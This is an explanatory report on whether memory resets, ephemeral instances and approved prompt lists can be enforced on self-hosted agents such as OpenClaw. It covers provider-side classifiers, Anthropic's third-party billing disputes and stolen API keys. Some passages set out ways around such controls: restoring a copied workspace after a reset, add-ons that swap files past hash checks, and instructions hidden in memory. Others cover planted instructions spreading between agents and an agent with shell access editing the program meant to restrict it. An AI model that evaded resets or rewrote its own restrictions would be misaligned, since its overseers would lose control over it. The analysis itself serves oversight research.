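# Enforcing memory and prompt restrictions on open-source and self-hosted AI agents

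## What would be restricted, and who controls it?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions, such as sending an email or editing a file, as well as produce text. The model's developer sets its parameters, or weights, during training, and they usually stay fixed while people use the model. The agent's behavior can still change over time, because the model's output also depends on the text it receives. Part of that text is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the program places before the conversation each time it calls the model. Another part is memory, which is text or records that the agent saves and the program later feeds back to the model.

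Some people propose limiting this kind of change by requiring an agent's operator, the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it, to wipe the agent's memory at intervals, run it as a series of short-lived copies, or choose its prompts from an approved list. A company that runs one agent on its own servers could adopt any of these rules immediately. But businesses, university labs and private individuals also run agents, often using free software on owned or rented machines, and it is far from clear who could make all of them follow a rule about the contents of a text file.

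The most prominent software of this kind is OpenClaw. It is an agent framework, the software around a model that assembles its prompt, stores its memory and runs its tools. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it as Warelay in November 2025 and gave it its present name at the end of January 2026. By March it had passed Linux in the all-time ranking of projects by stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026). It then had about 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks, which are copies of the code that others can alter and maintain separately. Neither figure measures how many agents are running, since starring a project takes only one click and many forks are inactive.

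Steinberger, who blogs as steipete, announced in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would take over OpenClaw. The foundation is a US non-profit whose slogan on the OpenClaw website is "Your agent, your machine, your rules". Other companies have followed OpenClaw's design. FitzGerald (2026), in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, lists equivalents from Xiaomi, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, along with NemoClaw, which Nvidia built directly on OpenClaw.

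### One turn of an OpenClaw agent

Suppose an operator sends their agent a WhatsApp message asking it to book a restaurant table for Friday. The Gateway, a program on the operator's machine, receives the message and assigns it to a session, the running record of one conversation. The Gateway then has to assemble everything the model will need, because the model retains nothing between calls.

As the developers explain in OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the framework builds a new system prompt for every run. Fixed sections come first: the available tools, a short safety reminder, the time zone and so on. After them the framework pastes in the contents of several plain text files from a folder known as the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* gives the purpose of each file, and these matter most here:

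| File | Contents | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, including how to use memory | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session, except those of helper agents |
| USER.md | The user's preferences and current projects | Every session, except those of helper agents |
| MEMORY.md | Long-term memory: lasting facts and standing decisions | The main private session |
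| Daily notes, one file per date | Observations and summaries from that day | When the model searches for them; the latest two days also load when the user starts a fresh session |

The details depend on the software that runs the model. For instance, when OpenClaw works through OpenAI's Codex, the model usually gets a pointer to MEMORY.md and looks things up as needed.

The files are short and read like notes to a new colleague. An unofficial guide, it-huset's *Phase 2*, includes a SOUL.md with the line "When in doubt, ask before acting externally" and a MEMORY.md that records a switch from one home-automation standard to another. In the sample in OpenClaw's *Context*, SOUL.md takes up 912 characters and AGENTS.md 1,742 of a 38,412-character system prompt. By default, OpenClaw cuts off any single file at 20,000 characters and the whole set at 60,000.

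The Gateway sends all this to the model together with the conversation so far. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. In the restaurant example, it might request Friday's calendar and then a search of the daily notes for anything about food. The Gateway runs each tool, adds the result to the input and calls the model again, until the model returns a final answer.

The Gateway then saves the transcript to a database on disk. The agent can also write to its files at any point, and its standing instructions encourage it to record lasting facts as it works, so "vegetarian" may end up in USER.md. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes two automatic processes, both on by default. Just before OpenClaw summarizes a conversation that has grown too long for the model's input, it runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save anything important to the day's note. A scheduled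 background job, called dreaming, later scores recent material and promotes some of it into MEMORY.md. To qualify, an item must score well, and the agent must have recalled it often enough and in response to varied enough searches.

So the model will receive a different prompt with next Friday's request, although nobody has retrained it. The model draws each reply *y* from a probability distribution p(*y* | *s*, *m*, *h*; θ), where θ stands for the weights, *s* for the standing instructions, *m* for the memory and *h* for the current conversation. Training fixed θ, but each turn can change *m*, and the next turn starts from the changed version. In OpenClaw a turn can also change *s*, because AGENTS.md and SOUL.md sit in the same folder as the memory and the agent has tools for editing files there. According to the it-huset guide, the agent may revise SOUL.md over time and should tell the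 user when it does.

*Self-Adapting AI Agents on OpenClaw*, a page from Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, gives an idea of how far the process can go. The lab's agents needed email, so they installed a mail bridge, configured it and wrote down the procedure for later sessions. When a restart removed software their browser depended on, they reinstalled it and wrote a startup script to prevent a repeat. The page is a showcase produced partly by the agents themselves and reports no measurements, but the behaviour it describes needs only the mechanism above.

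Other agents use the same mechanism as OpenClaw. Hermes, another open-source agent, also builds its prompt from files named SOUL.md, MEMORY.md and USER.md, according to *Prompt assembly* by its developer, Nous Research. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, starts each session by loading a file of instructions from the user and a set of notes the model wrote for itself.

### Resets, ephemeral instances and approved prompts

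A *reset* means deleting an agent's memory or returning it to a known earlier state. For example, if an agent saved a false claim from a scam email to its memory in April, its operator could restore the workspace to its 31 March version, using the version history that OpenClaw's developers recommend keeping.

OpenClaw's own commands use "reset" for something milder. According to OpenClaw's *Session management*, typing /reset in a chat starts a fresh session and leaves MEMORY.md in place. The command `openclaw memory reset` clears the search index but keeps the memory files. A thorough reset would also have to cover the transcripts, which OpenClaw stores outside the workspace. It might also have to cover things that nobody would call memory, such as the startup script that Bau Lab's agents wrote, which would remain even if all their notes were deleted.

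An *ephemeral instance* is a copy of an agent that its operator discards after a task and that passes no memory to the next copy. A firm might start an agent on a temporary virtual machine to sort one batch of invoices, then delete the machine and everything on it. OpenClaw's nearest equivalent is the incognito thread. It keeps its transcript in the computer's working memory rather than on disk, skips the automatic saving of notes, and expires after 24 hours or when the Gateway restarts, whichever comes first. However, the agent keeps its normal tools, so it may write files that remain after the thread expires.

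Destroying an instance does not make it ephemeral either, because its memory can be restored in a new one. NVIDIA's *How do I upgrade an AI coding agent's sandbox* explains that NemoClaw's rebuild command backs up the workspace, destroys the sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which the agent runs), creates a new one and restores the workspace. The command is meant for routine software upgrades, so it keeps the memory deliberately.

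An *approved prompt set* is a list of the only system prompts and instruction files an agent may run with. A clinic might approve one AGENTS.md and one SOUL.md for its appointment-booking agent. Before each run, software would compute a cryptographic fingerprint of both files and block the agent from starting if a single character had changed.

Two features of OpenClaw complicate that check. First, an add-on can replace the files as the framework loads them, so the copies on disk could pass inspection while the model receives something else. The documentation gives swapping in a different SOUL.md as an example. Second, memory files can contain instructions. OpenClaw's developers advise writing USER.md as "current imperative directives", and the framework pastes both USER.md and MEMORY.md into the prompt, so an instruction that the clinic had barred from SOUL.md could still reach the model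 through a memory file. Restricting only prompts or only memory would therefore leave a gap. Even a prompt that passes every check only influences the model. The developers describe the safety text in OpenClaw's prompt as advisory and point operators to separate policy settings for hard limits.

The first reason for such restrictions is persistence. A mistake in one conversation normally ends with it, whereas a mistaken lesson or a planted instruction in MEMORY.md goes into later prompts until someone removes it. The text can also spread from one agent to another. OpenClaw can import memory files from Codex, Claude Code and Hermes, and Flux, one of the agents around Bau Lab, started in a conversation with another agent, Ash, without the usual human setup. Once many slightly different copies exist, and operators keep some and abandon others, a kind of selection can occur. A persona file that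 keeps people chatting may spread for that reason, whether or not anyone wanted that quality or checked what came with it. Persistence and copying are ordinary features of today's software, but selection is more of a conjecture, and how strongly it acts on real agents is an open question.

### Four arrangements

Who could impose these restrictions depends on where the parts of the agent are located. A provider is a company that runs a model on its servers and sells access through a programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. An agent is self-hosted if it runs on a machine that the operator owns or rents, even if the model runs elsewhere. Four arrangements cover most cases.

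| Arrangement | Who can read the memory | Who can change the prompt | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** A company's own hosted agent | The company; the user, as far as the company allows | The company; the user, within the settings on offer | The company; the user can stop using it |
| **B.** A self-hosted framework calling a commercial API | The operator, in full; the provider, whatever part arrives with each call | The operator and the agent; the provider can add text of its own | The operator; the provider, by refusing calls, until the operator switches models |
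| **C.** A self-hosted framework using an open-weight model on rented servers | The operator; in principle the hosting company, for whatever sits unencrypted on its machines | The operator and the agent | The operator; the hosting company, until the operator moves elsewhere |
| **D.** Everything on the operator's own machine | The operator | The operator and the agent | The operator |

Google's Gemini belongs in row A when it orders food through the apps on a phone. Bau Lab's agent Doug, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, belongs in row B. The lab ran its agents on virtual machines from the hosting company Fly.io, which could also shut them down. The agent Ash runs on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Such a model can fit three of the four rows, because an operator can buy access to it through an API (B), load it onto rented servers (C) or, with enough hardware, run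 it at home (D).

In B, much of the agent's memory passes through the provider's servers during normal work, even though the provider holds none of the files. The framework has to send the persona, the instructions and the relevant memories so that the model can act on them. In D, none of this leaves the machine unless a tool sends it.

Operators can also move between the rows. FitzGerald notes that OpenClaw users can change models with a one-line command and keep their memories, preferences and connections to email or calendar. FitzGerald considers this the design's great merit because it frees users from a single company that watches everything and is hard to leave. It also gives operators a way around restrictions. An operator who dislikes a provider's rule in B can move the same agent to C or D with all its memory, though this means giving up some capability and supplying more hardware.

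### What an enforcer needs

Enforcing a reset or an approved prompt set requires the authority to set the rule, a way to check whether operators follow it, and a way to penalize those who don't. The company in A has all three because it owns the servers. Elsewhere, no single party has all three. A legislature can pass a rule for the hobbyist in D and fine violations, but it cannot see a folder on a home computer. The maintainers of a framework decide what their software does by default, but they cannot penalize a user who edits the code. A hosting company in C can close an account, but it would first need a reason to inspect what the account is running.

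It is especially hard to check whether operators comply with reset requirements. Suppose an operator must reset an agent on the first of every month. In OpenClaw's sample printout, AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md (the agent's name and style) and USER.md total 3,253 characters, or about three kilobytes. A MEMORY.md of similar length would double that. The day before the reset, the operator copies the folder holding these files to a memory stick. The next day the operator deletes the original, an inspector confirms that the files are gone, and the operator copies them back in less than a second. Nothing has been lost, since the weights never changed and, as the developers write in OpenClaw's documentation, "there is no hidden state". The next prompt can contain exactly the same text as the last one before the reset.

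An operator who never planned to cheat may still have a copy of the workspace on someone else's server when the inspector arrives. OpenClaw's developers recommend backing up the workspace to a private online repository in case a disk fails, and the it-huset guide shows how to have the agent do this automatically every six hours. The inspector can establish only that one folder was empty at one moment. To learn whether the reset lasted, the inspector would have to see what the model receives on later runs, and in D only the operator can see that.

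## What can a model provider see and refuse?

In arrangement B, where a self-hosted framework calls a commercial API, the provider learns about an agent only from the requests it receives. Each request contains an API key (a secret string that identifies the account to charge), the system prompt (usually with memory pasted in), descriptions of the available tools, and the conversation so far. Anything the agent looks up in its daily notes appears later in the conversation as a tool result.

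The framework usually resends everything with each call. In the restaurant example, the provider would receive SOUL.md three times before the agent had booked a table. Encryption protects the request as it crosses the internet, but the provider has to decrypt it to run the model on it.

Some APIs also let the operator leave the conversation on the provider's servers. The framework then sends only the newest message and a reference to the rest, and the provider looks up the history. How long the provider keeps this data also affects what it can check. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, a page of rules for its coding agent Claude Code, mentions Zero Data Retention, which the company offers to some organisations. A provider that keeps no copies can still check prompts as they arrive, but it can't compare them with last month's.

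### Why memory is hard to recognise

Suppose a request contains the sentence "The user is vegetarian and dislikes noisy restaurants." The agent may have saved it to MEMORY.md earlier, or it may come from an email the agent just opened or a form the user wants help with. In the notation used for OpenClaw, the framework combines the standing instructions *s*, the memory *m* and the conversation *h* into one request, *x*. Many different combinations produce the same *x*, so the provider can't determine *m* from *x*.

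Labels help a provider detect memory files only a little. If a framework puts the filename above each block of text, the provider could search for "MEMORY.md". But the search would also match a chat in which a programmer pastes a page of OpenClaw's documentation, and it could miss a framework that keeps its memory in a database, which may send no filename.

Confirming that an operator has deleted a file is harder still. Suppose a provider requires a memory reset on the first of every month, and on 2 June an agent's requests no longer contain anything it remembered in May. The operator may have deleted the files, or the agent may not have needed them that day. The provider could have the model ask the framework for a list of files in the workspace, but the framework runs on the operator's machine, so the operator could falsify the list.

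A provider can learn more from old text reappearing in prompts than from its absence. If a long passage from May reappears word for word in July, someone probably kept a copy. To notice this, the provider would have to store May's prompts for two months, and it would still need to rule out innocent explanations. The agent might read the passage from the company handbook every morning. A short fact, such as that the user is vegetarian, may reappear because the user mentioned it again.

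### Exact matching against an approved list

A provider that wanted to enforce an approved prompt set could start with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. It would compute the hash of each incoming system prompt and refuse any request whose hash was missing from its list. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. These are the first 16 for two toy prompts that differ in one letter:

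| Prompt | Start of its SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| hello world | b94d27b9934d3e08 |
| Hello world | 64ec88ca00b268e5 |

You can't tell from the second hash that the two prompts are nearly identical. This helps an enforcer, because adding even one word to an approved prompt changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same hash. It also means that an operator who corrects a typo has a new, unapproved prompt.

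Comparing prompts would take little computing power. Providers already compare them exactly for prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse earlier work when a request opens with the same text as a recent one. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026), Anthropic designs its own tools to get as much out of caching as possible.

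A provider would have trouble deciding what to hash. Because OpenClaw's system prompt includes memory, a hash of the whole prompt would change whenever the agent saved something new. The provider could require frameworks to send the fixed instructions and the memory in separate fields, and hash only the fixed instructions. But it would then have to accept the memory unchecked, and memory can contain instructions too, as in the clinic example.

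Someone would also have to compile the list of approved prompts. A company that sells one appointment-booking agent to two hundred clinics could submit its two instruction files and wait for approval, but the owner of a personal agent rewrites AGENTS.md whenever the agent does something they dislike. For users like that, the provider would have to approve either a few generic prompts that suit hardly anyone or more prompts than reviewers could read.

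### Classifiers and the cost of false flags

A classifier avoids the typo problem. It is a model, usually smaller than the one the customer is paying for, that reads each prompt and estimates how likely the prompt is to break a rule. The provider flags every prompt that scores above a chosen threshold. A classifier could recognise an instruction such as "copy your notes elsewhere before each reset" in many different wordings, including ones that differ only by a comma.

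However, a classifier can only judge what is in the text, so it may not be able to tell a two-year-old memory from a two-day-old one unless they are dated. It also makes mistakes, and when most customers are following the rule, even a small error rate produces many false flags.

In a hypothetical example, a provider has one million accounts, 1% of which breach a reset rule. Its detector catches 95% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

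| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In breach | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Complying | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| **All accounts** | **19,400** | **980,600** | **1,000,000** |

More than half of the flagged accounts have done nothing wrong. In general, if a share *b* of accounts is in breach, the detector catches a share *c* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *w* of the others, then the proportion of correct flags is

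*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*w*).

With the numbers above, 49% of flags would be correct. If only one account in a thousand is in breach, that share drops to about 9%. For 95% of flags to be correct at the original breach rate, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,000 complying accounts. I would be surprised if a detector got near that for reset rules, because so little of a breach shows up in the text.

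The 1% in this example is an error rate per account, but agents send many requests from each account. A person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Suppose a classifier wrongly flags only one request in 10,000. If the errors are independent, an innocent account that sends 1,000 requests in a day has a 1 − 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 9.5%, chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that day. A provider could wait for several flags before acting, but errors on the same agent are unlikely to be independent because every request repeats the same persona file.

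Human review would catch some of the mistakes. But at ten minutes per account, the 19,400 flags in the table would take about 3,200 hours to review, and the reviewers would have to read people's private notes.

### Stored memory, trained refusals and closed accounts

A provider has most control over memory that it stores itself. If it keeps conversations or notes on its servers, it can delete them after 30 days or refuse to save them, without relying on the operator to comply. But OpenClaw keeps its memory and transcripts on the operator's machine, so such a limit would have little effect on it. The provider could instead cap the length of each request. But OpenClaw's sample instruction and persona files total about three kilobytes, and a single contract that a user wants summarized may be thirty times as long. A cap low enough to exclude the memory would make the model useless for ordinary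 office work.

A provider that develops its own model can also train it to decline certain standing instructions. The developer collects prompts containing such instructions, pairs each with the response it wants, and trains the model on these pairs until it responds the same way to new examples. This works with any framework and needs no stored logs. But the model has no more information than the provider does, so it can decline an instruction to dodge resets but cannot detect whether a reset took place. The same instruction can also serve different purposes. "Copy your notes to a second machine" may be an attempt to get around a rule, or a sensible order from a firm that has to keep records for its auditors.

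Determined people often get past filters and refusals. ETN's *Rikolliset myyvät pääsyä kaupallisiin kielimalleihin*, a Finnish article on research by the security company Check Point, describes an attacker who used Claude Code against at least six organisations, although the model refused some of the tasks.

A provider might require only an email address and a payment card to open an account, or it might ask for a passport or a company registration number. Identity checks let the provider refuse someone whose previous account it closed, and they help a regulator identify whom to fine, but they don't show the state of the customer's agent.

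The provider's customer might not be the agent's operator, either. Anthropic has rules meant to ensure that they are the same. A company that builds Claude Code into its own product may not pay for or resell its users' access to Claude, and each user has to sign in with their own credentials. But Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, to customers who have accounts with those companies. If Anthropic closed someone's account, it would have to make sure that person did not return through one of those companies.

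Closing an account is the heaviest penalty a provider has. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of an Anthropic report, says Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware. The share of users Anthropic graded as medium or high risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Anthropic could grade them because the misconduct was in the requests themselves, since users have to describe the malware they want. Skipping a reset involves no such request, because the user just carries on as before.

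### Anthropic's dispute with third-party tools

The closest real test of these measures concerned pricing. Claude subscribers pay Anthropic a flat monthly fee for a usage allowance, between $20 and $200 for the main individual plans. API customers pay for every token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. For heavy users, the subscription was far cheaper. VentureBeat quoted a user of the forum Hacker News who said that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices.

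Anthropic meant the subscription for its own apps, including Claude Code. Some outside tools, including the open-source coding agent OpenCode, posed as Claude Code so that their users could use the subscription too. Anthropic blocked these tools in early January 2026. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness" (a harness is the framework around a model). The stated reason was that outside tools produced bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't diagnose, and that users tended to blame the model when something broke.

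Shihipar acknowledged that the abuse filters enforcing the block had also automatically banned some users' accounts by mistake, and said Anthropic was reversing the bans.

Reactions were mostly hostile. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the move "very customer hostile". Many developers thought the real reason was cost. Others had some sympathy with Anthropic. One wrote that the company could have closed accounts or billed users retroactively but had done neither. OpenCode's team launched a $200-a-month plan that reportedly reached the models through a business API. OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, also announced that OpenCode would work with OpenAI to let subscribers to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use their plans in OpenCode.

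In February, Anthropic put the restriction in writing. AlternativeTo's *Anthropic officially bans using subscription authentication for third-party Claude use* reported that the updated rules barred subscription logins everywhere except in Claude Code and on Claude.ai, and required developers of other products to use API keys. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce these rules without notice.

#### The end of subscription cover for OpenClaw

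On Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that subscriptions would stop covering OpenClaw and other third-party tools at noon Pacific time the next day. He wrote that Anthropic had not built its subscriptions "for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and called the change a matter of "engineering constraints" (The Indian Express, *'First they copy…' OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy*, 2026). The email to customers cited "an outsized strain on our systems" (TechRadar, *Bad news Claude users*, 2026).

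Part of the problem, according to VentureBeat, was that OpenClaw and similar tools often made poor use of prompt caching, so Anthropic had to process the same text repeatedly. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) put the cost of running one OpenClaw agent for a full day at $1,000 to $5,000 in API charges, depending on its tasks. That looks like the extreme end, since the same article estimates $0.50 to $2 per task, but even a much lighter user could cost more than a $200 subscription brought in.

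Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) notes that users could still run Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models through outside frameworks if they paid API prices or bought "extra usage", a pay-as-you-go supplement to the subscription. An operator who paid could keep the same agent, with its SOUL.md and memory unchanged. Anthropic wanted to change who paid for the computing and gave no safety reason for the rule.

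Steinberger, who had joined Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, less than two months earlier, saw a commercial motive. He and Dave Morin, an investor on OpenClaw's board, had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change but only delayed it by a week. Steinberger accused the company of copying popular features into its own closed product and then moving to "lock out open source". Cherny replied that the team were "big fans of open source" and had already contributed code to improve OpenClaw's use of the cache. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026), Steinberger included those improvements in the next release and credited Cherny with reducing the change's impact.

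Subscribers received a one-time credit worth a month's fee, discounts on extra usage, or a full refund on request. Some still reported that their costs had risen 10 to 50 times, according to The Next Web.

#### The HERMES.md fault

Three weeks later, a programmer with the username sasha-id noticed that Claude Code had run up $200.98 in extra-usage charges. The charges made no sense, because the dashboard for the $200-a-month plan showed 86% of the week's allowance unused, and the subscription covered Claude Code, which is Anthropic's own tool.

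Sasha-id looked for the cause in the project's commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to each saved change, and narrowed it down to a single string by repeatedly splitting the list in half. If a recent commit message contained "HERMES.md", Anthropic billed the request as extra usage. Messages with "hermes.md", "HERMES.txt" or "AGENTS.md" went through normally. A file named HERMES.md caused no trouble as long as the commit messages didn't mention it. Sasha-id published the finding on GitHub on 25 April.

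Anthropic was most likely searching the text of incoming requests for signs of Hermes, the open-source agent from Nous Research. Claude Code includes recent commit messages in what it sends to the model, so a commit message that mentioned a file looked like evidence of a rival framework. Shihipar, writing on Hacker News as trq_, promised everyone affected a full refund and extra credit equal to their monthly subscription. He added that Anthropic's support process had not been set up to pass such a complex bug to its engineers.

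A search for "MEMORY.md" could go wrong in the same way. The filter matched its string as designed, but the string did not reliably identify which program had sent the request. The user needed a careful experiment to find out why they were being charged, and an ordinary customer would probably have given up. A refund fixed the problem here, but the damage would have been harder to undo if a safety filter had closed the account of a small business that relied on its agent.

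#### What Anthropic and its users did next

In mid-May, Anthropic announced a compromise. From 15 June, subscribers would receive a separate monthly credit for outside tools and automated scripts, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan. Usage would be charged against the credit at API prices, and unused credit would expire. Many users disliked the terms. Theo Browne, a developer and YouTuber, told subscribers who relied on certain outside tools that their usage had shrunk by a factor of 25. Others replied to the announcement that they were switching to Codex, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered new business customers two free months of it.

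Anthropic suspended the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) said that third-party apps would continue to draw on subscription limits "for now". This did not seem to cover every tool. Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, a critical blog post from July, described a coding agent called Pi that still warned users Anthropic would bill them per token. In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to several of its plans.

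Between early January and mid-June, Anthropic blocked some tools, wrote a rule, extended it to OpenClaw, announced a replacement and then paused the replacement. Anthropic was well placed to enforce its rule because it owned the servers, wrote the terms and could charge the people who ignored them. It also only needed to know which program had sent a request, which is much easier to determine than whether an operator has reset an agent. Its enforcement changed what many users paid, but it also penalized some innocent customers and sent others towards a competitor, although it is unclear how many of those who threatened to leave did so.

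### Do providers hold a kill switch?

As long as most capable agents rely on a few companies' APIs, those companies seem to hold a kill switch. If agents began to cause serious harm, the companies could stop answering their requests, which would leave the agents without a model.

The Next Web cites an estimate of more than 135,000 running OpenClaw agents at the time of the April announcement, and The Decoder wrote that Anthropic probably handled most of OpenClaw's traffic. Cherny gave users less than a day's public notice before the new billing took effect. Anthropic could presumably have refused OpenClaw's requests altogether just as quickly.

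VentureBeat reports that Anthropic has also cut off whole companies. In June 2025, the coding tool Windsurf lost nearly all its direct capacity for Claude models with less than a week's warning. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access in August 2025. In January 2026, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude no longer responded in their code editor.

In these cases, developers who lost access to one provider looked to others. Windsurf asked its users to supply their own API keys and recommended Google's Gemini until Anthropic restored its access some weeks later. OpenCode turned to OpenAI. Steinberger pointed out in April that OpenAI and several Chinese companies still supported OpenClaw. One provider's refusal therefore stops an agent only until its operator chooses another provider. To stop it for longer, all the main providers would have to refuse it together, but they compete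 for customers, and in May one was offering free months to another's unhappy customers.

A shutdown also leaves the agent's memory unchanged, so the next model receives the same notes, including any planted instruction that caused the problem. A provider can therefore enforce resets and approved prompts mainly by threatening to refuse service, and the threat works only if the provider can tell who is breaking the rule.

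In an emergency, such as a planted instruction spreading between agents, a provider that learned of the instruction could search incoming requests for its exact text and refuse any that contained it. The provider would not need to know whether the text came from memory, and delaying the spread by a few days while operators cleaned their files or changed models might help a lot. Mistaken refusals would also matter less than usual, because they could be brief and the provider could explain them to the operator.

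#### Resold access

Switching providers is legal and open, but there is also a black market in which people use commercial models through other people's accounts. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers combine freely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency did not say how many attacks used open models and how many used resellers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security company Infrawatch found such frameworks on 8,105 internet hosts. Some of those hosts may belong to legitimate security testers, for whom the developers originally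 wrote the tools.

Much of the resold access starts with stolen credentials. ETN reports that one operation tracked by Check Point collected almost 3,000 working API keys and login credentials from more than 1,700 machines in about seven weeks. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking agent for sale on a criminal forum. The agent runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys, so the keys' owners pay for the attacks. The seller advertised 1,072 findings on 199 scanned machines, but Bitsight, the security company that studied the forum, could not verify this claim.

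Stolen keys undermine most of the measures described so far. An identity check leads to the victim, who may have passed it legitimately years ago. Closing the account cuts off the victim's access to the model but removes only one of the attacker's many keys. The provider can still run a classifier on the prompts, and this is probably its best chance of noticing the theft. If an account has been used for a year to summarize invoices, a sudden switch to scanning for vulnerabilities should stand out. An agent that only kept its memory past a deadline would be less noticeable.

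Bitsight also found that forum members were talking much more about open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek, which they can run on rented servers with no provider to check requests or ban accounts. Its figures count forum posts, so they are better evidence of interest than of use. Still, stricter provider rules would give these users another reason to leave. Ordinary customers, who would rather not change models, are the operators most likely to stay and comply.

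## What can the maintainers of an open-source framework enforce?

A provider sees only the requests a framework sends it. The framework's maintainers write the code that builds those requests and saves the memory, so they could put a reset or a prompt check where it would work best. They can influence operators in three ways. They choose the defaults, which apply until an operator changes them. They can ship controls that an operator may switch on. They can also run a registry, an online catalogue of add-ons, and refuse to list some of them.

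### A rule in AGENTS.md and a setting in the software

An operator who wants to stop an agent from rewriting its own persona could add "Never edit SOUL.md" to AGENTS.md. The model would probably follow this instruction most of the time, but everything else it reads can also influence it, including any email the agent has just opened. If the model outputs a call to edit the file anyway, the framework makes the edit.

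The operator could instead deny the agent the tools that change files, so that the framework blocks the edit whatever the model writes. This only works if the operator denies every such tool. According to OpenClaw's *Policy rule reference*, denying `write` does not deny `apply_patch`, which also edits files. The operator would also have to deny `exec`, because shell commands can change files. Without these tools, the agent can't save its own notes either.

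Neither approach binds the operator. OpenClaw's developers list tool restrictions, approvals for shell commands, sandboxing and limits on who may message the agent as hard enforcement, but say that operators can disable all of them by design. The agent has less freedom, because the tool it uses to edit OpenClaw's configuration cannot change the approval settings for shell commands and by default can change only a narrow set of other options. But OpenClaw treats anyone who can edit the configuration files directly as a trusted operator. That makes sense for a personal assistant, whose owner wants protection from strangers and from the agent's mistakes, but a reset rule would also have to bind the owner.

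The agent itself may also find a way around a setting. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) identifies self-extension as the distinguishing feature of OpenClaw-style agents, which can install add-ons or modify their own code. By default, OpenClaw runs shell commands on the operator's machine without asking for approval, and sandboxing is optional. An agent with that much access might edit the program meant to restrict it.

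### The default reset that OpenClaw removed

In the spring of 2026, OpenClaw by default started a new session for every agent at 4:00 a.m. local time. This was the mild kind of reset, which leaves MEMORY.md alone. Some users didn't know about it. In *Your AI Agent Forgets Everything at 4 AM*, Wu Long describes noticing that evening conversations were missing from the agent's memory files the next morning. Wu Long took a while to trace the problem to the daily reset, and the post offered other users a fix.

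The maintainers later dropped the default. According to the release notes in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, sessions now stay open across days unless the operator configures a reset. For eligible personal installations, the same release also turned on recall between an agent's private conversations, including what mattered just before a reset. Resets therefore became rarer and now remove less. With a few lines of configuration, operators can still schedule a reset daily or after a period of inactivity. LibreFang's *Session Auto-Reset* describes the same two options in another framework, where the default is "off".

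The maintainers changed one default, which altered the behaviour of every updated agent whose operator had left the setting alone. They could reverse the change just as easily. But people who want a personal assistant tend to see forgetting as a fault, so a project that competes for users has little reason to restore the old default.

### A policy plugin that reports problems

OpenClaw comes with a Policy plugin for operators who want their agents to follow written rules. The operator enables it, lists requirements in `policy.jsonc`, and runs `openclaw doctor --lint`, which compares the requirements with the current settings and reports each mismatch. If the policy bans Telegram and someone has connected the agent to it, the command reports the violation, but the agent keeps answering Telegram messages.

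OpenClaw's *Policy* states that the plugin "does not enforce tool calls or rewrite runtime behavior at request time", though some third-party guides claim that it blocks forbidden tool calls.

Its rules also cover little of what a reset or an approved prompt set would require. A policy can require that the agent has read-only access to its workspace, that it lacks file-editing tools, or that OpenClaw keeps past transcripts out of memory search. No rule sets a schedule for deleting memory. No rule checks the wording of SOUL.md, the agent's persona file, so an agent could pass every check with a banned instruction in that file. According to the June 2026 version of OpenClaw's documentation, the plugin's data-handling checks do not inspect transcripts or memory files.

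The plugin can produce a hash of its results as evidence for an auditor, which may help an employer that uses OpenClaw. The framework's separate audit log would be less helpful because it leaves out prompts, message text and filenames, and returns only the last 30 days of records.

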